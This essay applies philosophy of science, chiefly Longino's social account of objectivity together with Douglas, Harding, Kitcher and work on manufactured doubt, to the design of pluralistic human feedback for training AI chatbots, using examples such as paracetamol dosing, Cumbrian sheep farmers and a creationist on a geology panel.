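Suppose a clinic finds that children who drank the grandmother's tea coughed for 12 days on average, while other children coughed for 7. The staff conclude that the tea slows recovery. The grandmother replies that nobody makes the tea until a child has been coughing for a week. If she is right, the tea drinkers would have had longer coughs even if the tea did nothing, because children with shorter coughs never got it. The staff had assumed that families give the tea for mild and stubborn coughs alike. They can now test her objection by comparing the tea drinkers only with other children whose coughs lasted at least a week.

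In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) and *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), Longino explains why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Her argument starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. The clinic's staff inferred a cause from a correlation in their records, but logic alone does not justify that inference.

People use background assumptions to connect data to hypotheses, so the same data can support different hypotheses for people who assume different things. One of Longino's examples is a correlation between a hormone and a kind of behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones drive the processes in which they occur, rather than just being effects or by-products of them.

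Researchers rarely state such assumptions, because they take them for granted. A researcher who checks her own work will probably overlook an assumption she doesn't know she is making, and so will colleagues who share it. Social values can influence a conclusion just as unnoticed. Longino adds that an assumption shared by a whole community may grow stronger over time, because it seems to have survived all the community's criticism. To expose it, the community needs critics who do not share it, and they will often be outsiders.

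Longino therefore counts surviving criticism as part of what justifies a claim, alongside testing it against data. People have justified a claim in a narrow sense once it has survived criticism from every perspective within their community, and in a broad sense once it has also survived criticism from every perspective outside. No community can be sure it has met the broad standard, because some possible critics live too far away or have not been born yet.

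Longino still treats observation and experiment as the grounds that are hardest to overturn, so critics don't decide the facts. She also allows people to keep an assumption after someone points it out, provided it doesn't conflict with the data or with the community's other commitments. They only have to acknowledge it and be less confident. A good objection to a chatbot's answer might therefore lead to a caveat and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

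Outside criticism is most useful on factual questions whose answers depend on assumptions that go beyond the evidence. For example, the claim that the dose printed on a medicine packet is right for a frail woman of 80 depends on assumptions about how closely she resembles the people in the original studies. Critics would find little to correct in a claim about what dose the packet lists, because that claim barely goes beyond the evidence.

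### Longino's four conditions

Discussion can also spread the opinion of whoever dominates it. Longino sets four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge.

The community needs public venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. Scientists have journals, conferences and peer review. A developer that keeps the complaints it collects private does not meet this condition.

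Longino says that a community also "must not merely tolerate dissent" but must change its beliefs over time in response to criticism. This excludes a company that publishes every objection to its model's answers and then trains the next model exactly as before. The community does not have to accept every criticism, but a good argument must be able to change what it believes.

Public standards define what counts as a relevant criticism. They stop people from accepting or rejecting claims on private grounds, and they allow a community to set aside complaints that are irrelevant to its aims. For example, a complaint that an answer about a dose sounds unfriendly is no reason to change the number. People can criticise the standards too, and outsiders may judge whether a community meets its own.

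The last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which rules out agreement reached through political or economic power, or by excluding those who disagree. Longino later called it "tempered" equality. It does not give everyone the same authority on every subject regardless of training. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Longino writes that people can lose their equal standing when they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it. A pharmacist could not dismiss the grandmother's objection because of who she is, but a man who keeps repeating a refuted claim about paracetamol would not be entitled to a new hearing each time. However, somebody has to judge whether a critic has failed to respond, and a powerful group could use that judgement to exclude critics it dislikes.

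Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity as Longino defines it amounts to agreement on standards that depend on context. In her view, Longino's reason for wanting diverse scientists is good, but it is political and has little to do with knowledge. Her objection is close to the charge of relativism, the view that truth or justification holds only relative to a group. The answer to it depends partly on whether criticism by outsiders has led to more accurate claims in practice.

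### Eight kinds of objectivity

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004). Two concern how people interact with the world, three how an individual reasons, and three how a group reaches agreement. The examples here apply these senses to paracetamol.

| Sense | What makes a claim objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
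| Manipulable | People can use it to intervene reliably in the world | Doctors use blood levels of the drug to decide who needs the antidote |
| Convergent | Independent methods lead to the same result | Laboratory studies and hospital records point to the same danger level |
| Detached | The reasoner did not put wishes in place of evidence | A manufacturer's scientist reports an unwelcome result |
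| Value-free | No values played any part in the reasoning | A scientist claims to have set a safe limit without weighing any harms |
| Value-neutral | The reasoner took a balanced position across a range of values | A review gives fair weight to both pain relief and caution |
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result | A program checks answers against a key |
| Concordant | People agree when asked separately | Ten annotators choose the same answer |
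| Interactive | People agree after open argument | Annotators settle on an answer after challenging one another's reasons |

Douglas argues that none of these senses of objectivity can replace the others, and that all except the value-free sense are worth having in the right circumstances. She rejects the value-free ideal because scientists must make value judgments, such as which errors would be worse, and hiding those judgments makes them harder to examine.

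When developers measure how often annotators agree, they are testing for concordant objectivity. Agreement protects against one person's quirks, but Douglas warns that a whole group can share an illusion. Interactive objectivity requires people to argue and find out why they disagree. It can still fail if everyone in the discussion has the same bias, so it needs diverse participants. They also need enough competence to follow the argument. Stricter tests of competence are likely to make the group less diverse, and Douglas sees no way to remove this tension.

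González Barman and colleagues rely on both interactive and value-neutral objectivity in their case for pluralistic feedback, but the two suit different questions. A balanced position, the aim of value-neutral objectivity, makes sense when reasonable people weigh pain relief and caution differently, though Douglas would not balance racist or sexist values against others. Balancing factual claims can be dangerous. If one annotator says the daily limit is eight tablets and another says twelve, ten is not a neutral answer, and treating the two numbers as equally credible would be false balance if the evidence clearly favours eight. Interactive objectivity would require both annotators to give their evidence, and one would probably have to withdraw their claim.

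### Harding's strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) that open criticism is not enough, because ordinary scientific methods can remove only the values on which researchers differ. If a scientific community excludes women and Black people, and everyone in it benefits from sexism and racism, its members are unlikely to notice sexist and racist assumptions in their work, however carefully they follow those methods.

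Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, asks researchers to start from questions that arise in the lives of marginalised people, and to study their own community as critically as they study anything else. One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have done most of the work of caring for children, the sick and the old, and men who relied on this work could easily see it as natural rather than as labour that needed explaining. Someone who starts from the carers' lives will ask why society assigned the work to them.

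Harding holds that the lives of marginalised people provide the questions for research, not that marginalised people are automatically right. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of people with power, and men can also ask questions that start from women's lives. Her account differs from Longino's mainly in focus. Longino requires that no relevant perspective be excluded, while Harding holds that some social positions are better starting points than others. Harding also wants to examine how researchers choose their problems, which happens before anyone has a claim to criticise.

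Applied to AI feedback, Longino's conditions would let a wide range of people challenge a model's answers. Harding's strong objectivity would also let marginalised people choose some of the questions. A carer might ask how to give paracetamol to a man who cannot swallow tablets, a question that a panel of healthy young graduates might never think to test. Developers can adopt this idea without accepting Harding's broader claim that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs. Supporting that claim would require comparing many research projects, including those in which such values led people to false beliefs.

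### Primates, sheep and drug trials

González Barman and colleagues cite primatology as an example of a correction that depended on researchers' standpoints. Explanations of primate hierarchies emphasised males and neglected the active role of females, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

A change in method helped establish the correction. In 1974 the American primatologist Jeanne Altmann published an influential paper on how to observe animals. Researchers who wrote down whatever caught their eye would record too much conspicuous behaviour, such as fights, so she recommended following one chosen animal at a time for a set period, whatever it was doing. Long-term studies of savanna baboons found that males move between troops, while females usually stay in the troop where they were born and take a rank close to their mother's, so the females give the troop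 much of its lasting structure.

It is hard to say how much of this came from women's standpoint. In the 1950s, Japanese researchers, most of them men, described how macaques inherit their mothers' rank. They were outsiders to the American and European tradition, and they watched known individuals over long periods. The case supports Longino's view that outsiders notice what others miss, but the relevant difference was not always gender. Once critics raised the problem, men and women could check the answer with the same methods.

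The second case began with the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. After the accident, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, at first for three weeks. Officials expected contamination to fall quickly because they relied on knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium. But caesium stayed available to plants in the acid, peaty soils of the hills, and sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

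The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with the scientists in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996). In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on plots and fenced sheep in on them to see whether the mineral would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, but did not acknowledge the farmers' criticism. The farmers had detected the false assumption about sheep but not the mistake about the soil, which came to light because contamination failed to fall as predicted.

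AIDS activists in the United States had more influence. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how they challenged the design of drug trials in the late 1980s. Many researchers wanted "clean" data from patients who took no other treatments. Activists pointed out that for desperately ill people a trial might be the only way to get a new drug. Some patients hid other medicines they were taking, shared pills with other participants, or had their pills tested to see whether they were placebos. Strict rules could therefore produce data that only looked clean.

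AIDS activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers, and some statisticians already agreed with them that trials should more closely resemble ordinary medical practice. Researchers widened the entry criteria for some trials and allowed patients to take other necessary drugs. Activists also gained seats on the committees of the main government-funded trial network. They were not right about everything, and after early hopes for the drug AZT faded, some who had campaigned for faster drug approval asked for stronger evidence first.

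The activists came closer than the farmers to meeting Longino's conditions. They won a venue through protest and learned the researchers' standards, and some of their criticism changed the trials. But in both cases the critics knew things from experience that the scientists did not, which suggests another explanation of why they were right.

### Outsiders as unrecognised experts

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans gave that explanation in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They think it is misleading to call the sheep farmers laypeople, because the farmers were experts on hill sheep through experience rather than a degree. Officials failed to recognise that expertise.

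Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to do the work of a field, as the farmers did with sheep. People with interactional expertise can discuss a field intelligently with its specialists but can't do the work themselves. The AIDS activists acquired this second kind through study, and could then combine it with what they knew about patients' lives. Collins and Evans conclude that technical discussions should include experienced people without credentials, but that being a citizen entitles someone to a say only in the political decisions.

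If they are right, nationality, age and gender are crude guides for choosing who should comment on factual questions. A panel representative of the British population would probably have included no sheep farmers from the Cumbrian hills. For questions about the tea, a developer would do better to recruit people who make it, parents who have given it to children, and doctors who have treated those children. A different group should usually judge the wedding joke.

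But it is not always clear in advance whose experience matters. The scientists in Cumbria thought their question was about caesium and soil, but it was also about the habits of sheep. A developer that recruits only the people it already considers relevant could make the same mistake. A broad panel can help find unexpected knowledge if its members can say what they know. Wynne also argued, against Collins and Evans, that experts should not be free to decide alone what a public issue is about.

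Their explanation also fits the primatologists less well. The women who changed the field had scientific training and credentials. If their position as women helped them notice what their colleagues had missed, their case supports having more diverse experts, which a developer could do without consulting laypeople. The sheep and AIDS cases support the wider step of giving experienced people without credentials a way to object. None of the three cases shows that a random group of people would improve factual answers by voting.

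Scholars picked all three cases partly because the outside criticism succeeded. The cases show that outsiders can correct experts, but not how often outsiders are wrong. A developer that invited criticism of medical answers would receive many mistaken objections along with the valid ones.

### What AI feedback would need

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator who ranks answers never hears why someone else chose differently. If she notices a mistake, nobody has to respond to her objection, which enters the training data as one more preference. InstructGPT's annotators had a chat room, but it was for asking the researchers questions.

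Other arrangements would come closer to what Longino asks for. Annotators could write down their reasons. They could also take part in a Delphi process, in which people answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Or they could talk to one another before giving a final judgement.

| Method | Can annotators criticise one another? | Can a single objection change the result? | Main weakness |
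|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings | No | Only as one vote | Nobody learns the reasons |
| Written reasons | Only if others can read them | Only if someone acts on them | Critics may get no reply |
| Delphi rounds | Yes, anonymously | Yes, if it persuades others | The organiser controls the summaries |
| Discussion and revision | Yes, directly | Yes, if it persuades others | Confident people may dominate |

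González Barman and colleagues, who suggested Delphi rounds for annotators, connect them to interactive objectivity but report no trial.

Some evidence comes from data labelling, which supplies training data for many AI systems. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built a system called Cicero that paired crowd workers who had given different answers and let them argue by text chat. One task was to decide whether a sentence stated a particular fact, such as where someone had lived. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system that only showed workers someone else's written justification. Workers could find the correct answers in the text in front of them, so the gain might be smaller for a drug dose, which they would have to look up.

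Discussion can also help people estimate facts that are not in front of them. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them discuss some of the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates. However, the experiment did not select people for differing standpoints.

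In a 2022 project described by González Barman and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues asked people in Britain for opinions on political and moral issues and trained a language model to write statements that groups with differing views would support. Participants preferred its statements to those written by people or by other models. In a follow-up, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), participants also criticised a draft statement, and the model revised it in response. This gave critics a venue and some uptake of their criticism. But the questions were mostly about public policy, and the researchers judged the model by whether people endorsed its statements, so the results do not show that such a process makes factual answers more accurate.

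Too much communication can make a group less accurate. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who share results over different networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups were most likely to settle on the right hypothesis when each member heard from only two neighbours. When everyone heard from everyone else, the group sometimes settled permanently on the wrong one. Zollman suggests that scientists gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because the rival theory, that acid causes them, had spread so quickly. Later work found that the effect nearly disappears in larger groups, or when one hypothesis is much better than the other.

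The philosopher Miriam Solomon raises a broader worry about consensus, arguing that rival theories often preserve different pieces of evidence, which people may overlook when they try to agree. Her study of consensus conferences at the US National Institutes of Health found that they tended to take place after researchers had reached agreement, and did more to publicise it than to resolve disputes. A developer could reduce both risks by recording each annotator's first judgement before any discussion, keeping groups small, and letting annotators report that they still disagree.

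Discussion would be expensive, though perhaps not prohibitively so. If three annotators spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, they would need 16,500 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for each of the original 40 contractors. To save money, a developer might have annotators discuss only the answers they disagreed on. That would miss the mistakes that worry Longino most, because people who all share a false assumption will agree from the start. The developer would also have to send some unanimous answers to outsiders, such as people from another country or with experience of the condition in question.

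Uptake would require a way for objections to reach the training signal, and rubrics could provide one. A pharmacist could check the annotator's objection to the assumed tablet strength and, if it was right, add a criterion that rewards answers for asking about strength. That one objection would then affect thousands of answers, no matter how many other annotators had missed the problem. If the pharmacist rejected the objection, she would have to give a reason that the annotator could challenge. Publishing the rubric would also give everyone a shared standard to criticise.

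Equality of authority is harder to arrange, because developers pay annotators and can stop hiring them. An annotator who keeps objecting to the instructions may do poorly on the company's quality checks, especially if those checks reward agreement. Letting annotators object anonymously would help, as would having someone outside the company review the objections it rejects.

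## The relativism objection and the replies to it

If a developer has to answer objections from people of every background, it may seem to have made facts negotiable. Someone who dislikes the official dose limit for paracetamol, or geologists' estimate of the Earth's age, could join a panel and press for a different answer. Critics call this relativism, but they use the word for several complaints that need different replies.

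### What the objection claims

Its boldest form concerns truth:

1. Under pluralistic feedback, an answer is correct if a diverse panel accepts it.
2. Panels with different members will accept different answers.
3. So a claim can be true for one panel and false for another.

In *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a forum post of self-described rambling thoughts, a non-expert worries that models that users adjust through feedback might come to treat truth as "whatever everyone thinks". Ordinary RLHF gives some reason for this worry, because a reward model learns only what raters prefer. But supporters of pluralistic feedback don't have to accept that truth is whatever people think. They can say that training has gone wrong when annotators give a high score to an answer with the wrong drug dose, which would not be an error if the right answer were simply the one annotators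 preferred.

A more careful form concerns justification:

1. Whether people have good reason to accept a claim depends on their community's standards.
2. Communities have different standards, and nobody can judge them from a position outside all communities.
3. So two communities can have good reason to accept contradictory claims, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

This argument is harder to dismiss because Longino accepts something close to its first premise.

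Other critics warn of false balance, which is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Their objection does not depend on a theory of truth. They point out that a panel may include supporters of claims with strong evidence and of claims with weak evidence. If training preserves the disagreement, the model may learn to give both sides equal space, and readers will take this as a sign of equal evidence. The answer can then mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

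Newspapers have made this mistake without being influenced by relativism. *Balance as bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) studied articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural causes alone could explain it.

### Standing to criticise and being right

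Longino's four conditions (public venues, uptake of criticism, public standards and tempered equality) let people criticise a claim, but they don't make the critics right. The grandmother who said that families use her tea only after a week of coughing made a claim the clinic could check. If the clinic had found that most families use it on the first day, her objection would have failed, however often she repeated it.

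Longino also does not define truth as whatever a panel accepts. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) reads her as holding that scientists aim for statements, models and images that conform to reality, as a good map conforms to the land. If a panel unanimously approved a map with a bridge in the wrong place, the map would still be wrong.

To avoid false balance, developers can keep a record of every objection without giving each one equal space in the model's answers. The forum post suggests rewarding models for flagging controversial claims and acknowledging opposing views, so that users know how common or rare a belief is. That would help with values, but on factual questions the popularity of a belief is a poor guide to the evidence for it. Derek Koehler found in 2016 that people who were shown how many experts took each side thought the experts were more divided if they also read a comment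 from one expert on each side. A model that mentions a dissenting view should therefore explain who holds it and how well the evidence supports it.

*Empiricism all the way down*, a defence of value-neutral science, objects that Longino's remedy for bias is too demanding to work in practice. A developer that hears from only some of the relevant critics can still find mistakes, but it should not claim that the result has survived criticism from all of them.

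### Haack's and Kitcher's criticisms

In *Science as Social? Yes and No* (1996), the philosopher Susan Haack accepts that scientists depend on one another's work and criticism. But she distinguishes a community's acceptance of a claim from its warrant, which depends on how good the evidence is. A community can accept a claim for which it has poor evidence, even if its members discussed it politely. Haack also objects to letting values fill the gap between data and theory, because wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is. She argues that people should say they don't know when the evidence does not settle a question.

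Longino would reply that people cannot avoid the gap by waiting for more data, because they need background assumptions to treat any data as evidence. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she also accuses Haack, Kitcher and Goldman of treating social influences and rational thought as opposites. Kitcher rejects this accusation, pointing out that all three had argued that scientists can get closer to the truth by interacting.

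Haack and Longino are both partly right, and a developer can use both points. If pharmacists don't know whether the tea interacts with a cough medicine, the model's answer should state this, and no panel's preference should decide it. But the pharmacists may not realise that they don't know until someone questions an assumption they all share. Diverse critics can help find the gap, and Haack's advice then applies to the model's answer.

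In 1994 Kitcher argued that Longino's account made truth itself relative. By 2002 he thought her position was better than its rivals, including his own earlier view that science aims at one complete account of nature. But he found her pluralism unclear. He accepts a modest version, in which people need different partial accounts for different purposes, just as they need different maps. What belongs on a map depends on the user's interests, but once that is settled, the map is either accurate or not.

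Longino wants to allow for accounts that may be impossible to reconcile, an idea Kitcher finds baffling ("utter mystery descends"). In *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), he insists that all true statements and accurate models must be consistent with one another, although the theories scientists accept at any given time may not be. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom conflicted with the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Physicists typically treat such a conflict as a reason to do more research. Kitcher asks Longino for a clear example of accurate accounts that cannot be reconciled.

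She answers in *The Fate of Knowledge* that the context of a statement fixes the conditions under which it is true, so people cannot always compare statements from different contexts. In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), she examines research on aggression. Behaviour geneticists divide the differences between people into inherited and environmental parts, while other researchers study how particular kinds of upbringing affect children. She argues that these approaches divide up the possible causes in different ways and cannot be combined into one account. That may be true, but it does not seem to be the example Kitcher asked for, because researchers who measure different things need not contradict each other.

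Kitcher's requirement of consistency is the better guide for a chatbot's factual answers. If one panel says a dose damages the liver and another says the same dose does not damage it in the same patients, at least one panel is wrong, and the developer should look for the mistake.

Kitcher also warns of "a serious problem in letting the uninformed vote", which he thinks Longino recognises but does not solve. He suggests first asking what including more people is supposed to achieve. Sometimes researchers overlook the right hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are not among them. He calls this the Millian problem, after John Stuart Mill. In primatology, for example, women noticed that apparently subordinate males could father many offspring by befriending females. In other cases the research is accurate but serves only some people's needs, which he calls the interest problem.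 He cites the estimate that 10% of the world's research resources go to diseases that make up 90% of the burden of illness.

AI developers can have both problems, and can fix both without putting the truth of an answer to a vote. If no annotator notices that a model assumes the wrong tablet strength, the developer needs more varied critics. If the model gives excellent advice on hair loss and poor advice on tuberculosis, the developer needs to change which questions it tests and pays for.

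### When two open communities disagree

The objection about justification is hardest to answer when two communities both meet Longino's conditions and still reach different conclusions. This could happen because public standards vary. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed standards for choosing theories, including accuracy, simplicity, consistency with other accepted theories and breadth of scope. Longino compares these with standards she finds in feminist research, which include novelty, attention to different kinds of causes and usefulness for human needs. The two lists share only agreement with observation.

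Suppose two groups of researchers have the same data on children's coughs. One prefers a simple theory that explains recovery by the type of virus. The other prefers a theory in which recovery also depends on how housing, diet and care at home interact with the virus. Both theories fit the data so far, and each group has listened to its own critics.

Longino's account still constrains both groups. If new observations clearly contradict one of the theories, its supporters cannot save it by saying that they value simplicity or human needs. Each group can also criticise the other's standards and check whether the other meets the standards it claims to hold. Both theories may be justified in the narrow sense described earlier, having survived criticism within their own groups, but neither is justified in the broad sense until its supporters have answered outside critics, including the other group.

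This leaves a mild relativism about justification, because what people can reasonably believe depends on the evidence and criticism available to them. Few opponents of relativism would deny that. A doctor in 1900 could reasonably believe something that later research refuted, even though the belief was false all along.

The harder case is a disagreement that would remain after the groups had exchanged every argument. If they differ about which theory is more useful, both may keep their preference, but if they make contradictory claims about what happens to children, one group is wrong even if nobody can yet tell which. A chatbot should then describe both views, explain why they differ, and express less confidence.

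Some critics think the conditions depend on prior commitments. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (2001) concludes that Longino's attempt to combine inclusion with a realist view of science fails. *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* (2023) argues that her account relies on a form of political liberalism. If that is right, a community that rejects intellectual equality has no reason to accept her conditions just because liberals do. The best reply is the practical one that closed groups miss errors outsiders can see, although the cases described earlier do not show how often this happens.

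### A creationist on the geology panel

Suppose a developer recruits a panel to review a model's answers about geology. A young-earth creationist, who believes God created the Earth about 6,000 years ago, asks to join, saying the panel would not be diverse without him.

The developer should let him submit objections, and his first one may be reasonable. Geologists often date a crystal by measuring how much of its uranium has turned into lead. Half of any uranium-238 turns into lead in about 4.5 billion years, so a crystal that has lost a tenth of its uranium-238 this way is about 680 million years old. He objects that this method assumes a constant rate of decay and no lead in the crystal at the start. Longino wants critics to expose background assumptions like these.

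Geologists can answer him. They often use zircon, a mineral that takes in uranium but very little lead as it forms. They also compare the ages given by two kinds of uranium that decay at different rates, because those ages would usually conflict if a crystal had gained or lost lead. To fit the Earth's 4.5 billion years of decay into 6,000 years, uranium would have had to decay about 750,000 times faster on average, releasing enough heat to melt rock. Researchers have also counted about 60,000 yearly layers in Greenland's ice without using radioactivity.

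The creationist can respond with new evidence or by finding a fault in these answers. RATE, a creationist research project, proposed in 2005 that radioactive decay had once been much faster, but acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of the heat this would have produced. That is a real response to criticism, but it does not weaken the geologists' case. If the creationist merely repeats the first objection, the panel has no duty to start again.

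He might say instead that scripture overrides any measurement. The panel can set that aside, because its purpose is to find out what the physical evidence shows. A relativist will reply that the panel is just imposing its standards on the creationist. But the creationist relied on the same standards when he questioned the measurements. He also cannot easily claim to represent a second community that meets Longino's conditions. Answers in Genesis, a prominent creationist organisation, requires its staff to accept that no evidence that contradicts scripture can be valid. A group with this rule has decided in advance not to change its mind on the matter, so it fails the condition of uptake.

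The creationist could still help the developer with questions such as what creationists believe about the Grand Canyon. He can tell whether an answer describes those beliefs accurately and without contempt, which the geologists may judge badly. But if a user asks how old the Earth is, the model should say about 4.5 billion years, and giving creationism equal space would be false balance.

### Dissent in bad faith

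The creationist in this example is sincere, but some critics only want to keep an argument going. In 1954 American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research on smoking and health. Over the following decades they funded studies that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look less certain than it was. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

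Such critics can look like model scientific participants because they publish studies, cite data and ask for more evidence. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, therefore tried to define when dissent damages knowledge instead of improving it.

Their main case is the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that showed a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the 20th century after centuries of smaller changes. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither a climate scientist, published a criticism in 2003 that used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they argued that a statistical convention had produced the graph's shape. Biddle and Leuschner reply that McIntyre and McKitrick had discarded a real warming pattern as noise.

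Biddle and Leuschner report that the *Wall Street Journal* then portrayed McIntyre as a kind of modern Galileo. Citing that article, Congressman Joe Barton demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to spend time dealing with lawyers and writing replies. Some climate scientists have also said they made weaker claims to avoid attack. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the size of this effect needs more research. A developer under similar pressure might train its model to hedge about settled facts, which would be another way of creating false balance.

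Biddle and Leuschner do not think bad motives are a good test. Scientists who want fame or money often do useful work, some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove what someone's motives are. They propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences beyond science.
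2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those risks fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows how the conditions work. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found harmful effects, but no industry-funded study did. Bisphenol A is harmful because it resembles oestrogen, yet some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Using that strain violated a standard of toxicology. It reduced the risk of a false alarm, which would cost manufacturers money, and increased the risk of missing a danger to the public.

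By contrast, Biddle and Leuschner would call a careless attack on Einstein's theory of simultaneity bad science but not harmful dissent. No powerful group has money at stake, so physicists would not have to answer it repeatedly.

Other philosophers doubt that such criteria work. *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín 2014) considers two common requirements, that dissenters respond to criticism of their own views and that they share some standards with the people they criticise, and concludes that both fail. The first could fail because a stubborn critic may be right, and the second because a critic of bad standards should not have to accept them first. *The Fight Against Doubt* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann) argues more broadly that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that strategies for fighting it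 can make matters worse. The two philosophers also object to a test the historian Naomi Oreskes proposed, which, as the philosopher Boaz Miller describes it, looks for bad faith combined with a financial conflict of interest.

The hockey stick dispute supports some of these doubts. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee found that Mann's statistical convention could bias the shape of such graphs and did not recommend it, although the convention seemed to have had little effect on the result. The committee broadly supported the finding that recent warmth was unusual. Someone applying the condition about conventional standards in 2005 would have found faults on both sides, and silencing McIntyre and McKitrick would have suppressed a partly valid criticism.

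*On epistemically detrimental dissent* suggests a simpler account, in which the core problem is skewed science that reaches the public effectively. Severe consequences and outside agendas make this more likely but do not define it. This account better handles the case of an environmental group that exaggerates a danger, which Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would miss because the group does not favour producers. But they offered their conditions only as sufficient for harm, so dissent that does not meet them may still be harmful.

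Developers collecting feedback on AI answers can avoid much of this dispute by judging the objections rather than the objectors' motives. Suppose a campaign sends in the same false claim about paracetamol 1,000 times. A pharmacist who spent 20 minutes on each message would need 333 hours. If the developer groups identical objections, she needs only 20 minutes, and she can publish her answer and ask for new evidence before reopening the question. Grouping also protects her judgement. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that manufactured criticism can encourage intellectual vices in people who work under it. A pharmacist who has read the same claim hundreds of times may well dismiss the next valid objection unread.

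Knowing who paid for an objection still helps in deciding how carefully to check its data. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, argues that protecting public debate requires revealing manufactured dissent, even though critics rightly worry about disqualifying people unfairly. But finding out who paid for an objection conflicts with letting annotators object anonymously. An outside reviewer could reduce this conflict by recording annotators' financial interests without giving the company their names.

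### What a panel settles when it votes on values

A vote can't change what a dose does to the liver, but it is less clear that anything besides people's judgements makes the wedding joke acceptable or unacceptable. If a panel in one country approves the joke and a panel in another rejects it, a developer that follows both may seem to have made right and wrong depend on location.

But a panel with what Coyne calls authority decides only what the system may do. When a parliament legalises the death penalty, an opponent can consistently say that parliament had the right to decide and made the wrong decision. She could not say this if the vote had made the death penalty right. Similarly, two panels can give a chatbot different rules about jokes without showing that morality differs between their countries. Relativists and people who believe in universal moral truths can both accept this arrangement.

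The developer has to keep the same distinction in training, because a reward model trained on answers to "Should the model be allowed to write this?" may still lead a chatbot to speak as if it had learned answers to "Is this morally right?" Suppose a panel allows recipes with meat because 90% of its members see nothing wrong with eating it. The model may then provide the recipes, but it should not tell a vegetarian that the vote proves her wrong. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* uses a similar example and calls for models that can reason from an unpopular moral premise without reopening the debate every time.

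### Human rights as a floor

Some panels might vote for rules that demean people. To prevent this, González Barman and colleagues would set a minimum standard based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This proposal is hard to reconcile with relativism about values, since it would overrule a panel even if all its members favoured racism.

González Barman and colleagues defend the declaration as a minimum consensus that many countries already accept, at least in law. Wide acceptance makes it a practical choice but cannot be the whole justification, because the floor would then disappear if enough governments changed their minds. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948 with 48 votes for, none against and eight abstentions. South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, abstained, but that did not make apartheid more acceptable there. The declaration's first article, which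 says that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, gives a better reason for the floor.

The floor clearly rules out an instruction to reward answers that call one race inferior. It gives little guidance on a mildly sexist joke, because the declaration protects both freedom of expression and equality. It should not decide factual questions either. If an annotator says that a disease is more common in one ethnic group, the developer should check the medical evidence. If the annotator adds that members of this group deserve worse care, the floor excludes that judgement.

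It is less clear whether developers should exclude people as well as instructions. González Barman and colleagues ask whether the pool should include a rater whose ratings reflect a sexist outlook, but leave the question open. Removing everyone with unacceptable views would require a test of opinions, and a developer could easily widen that test to remove people who merely disagree with the developer. Rejecting particular ratings is safer, though it will miss prejudice that affects a rater's judgements in less obvious ways.

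Someone also has to apply the floor. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the pluralistic panel they propose may include members with racist or sexist values, who would then be interpreting a limit on their own views. The company is no better suited to apply it, since it may want to avoid offending customers or a government.

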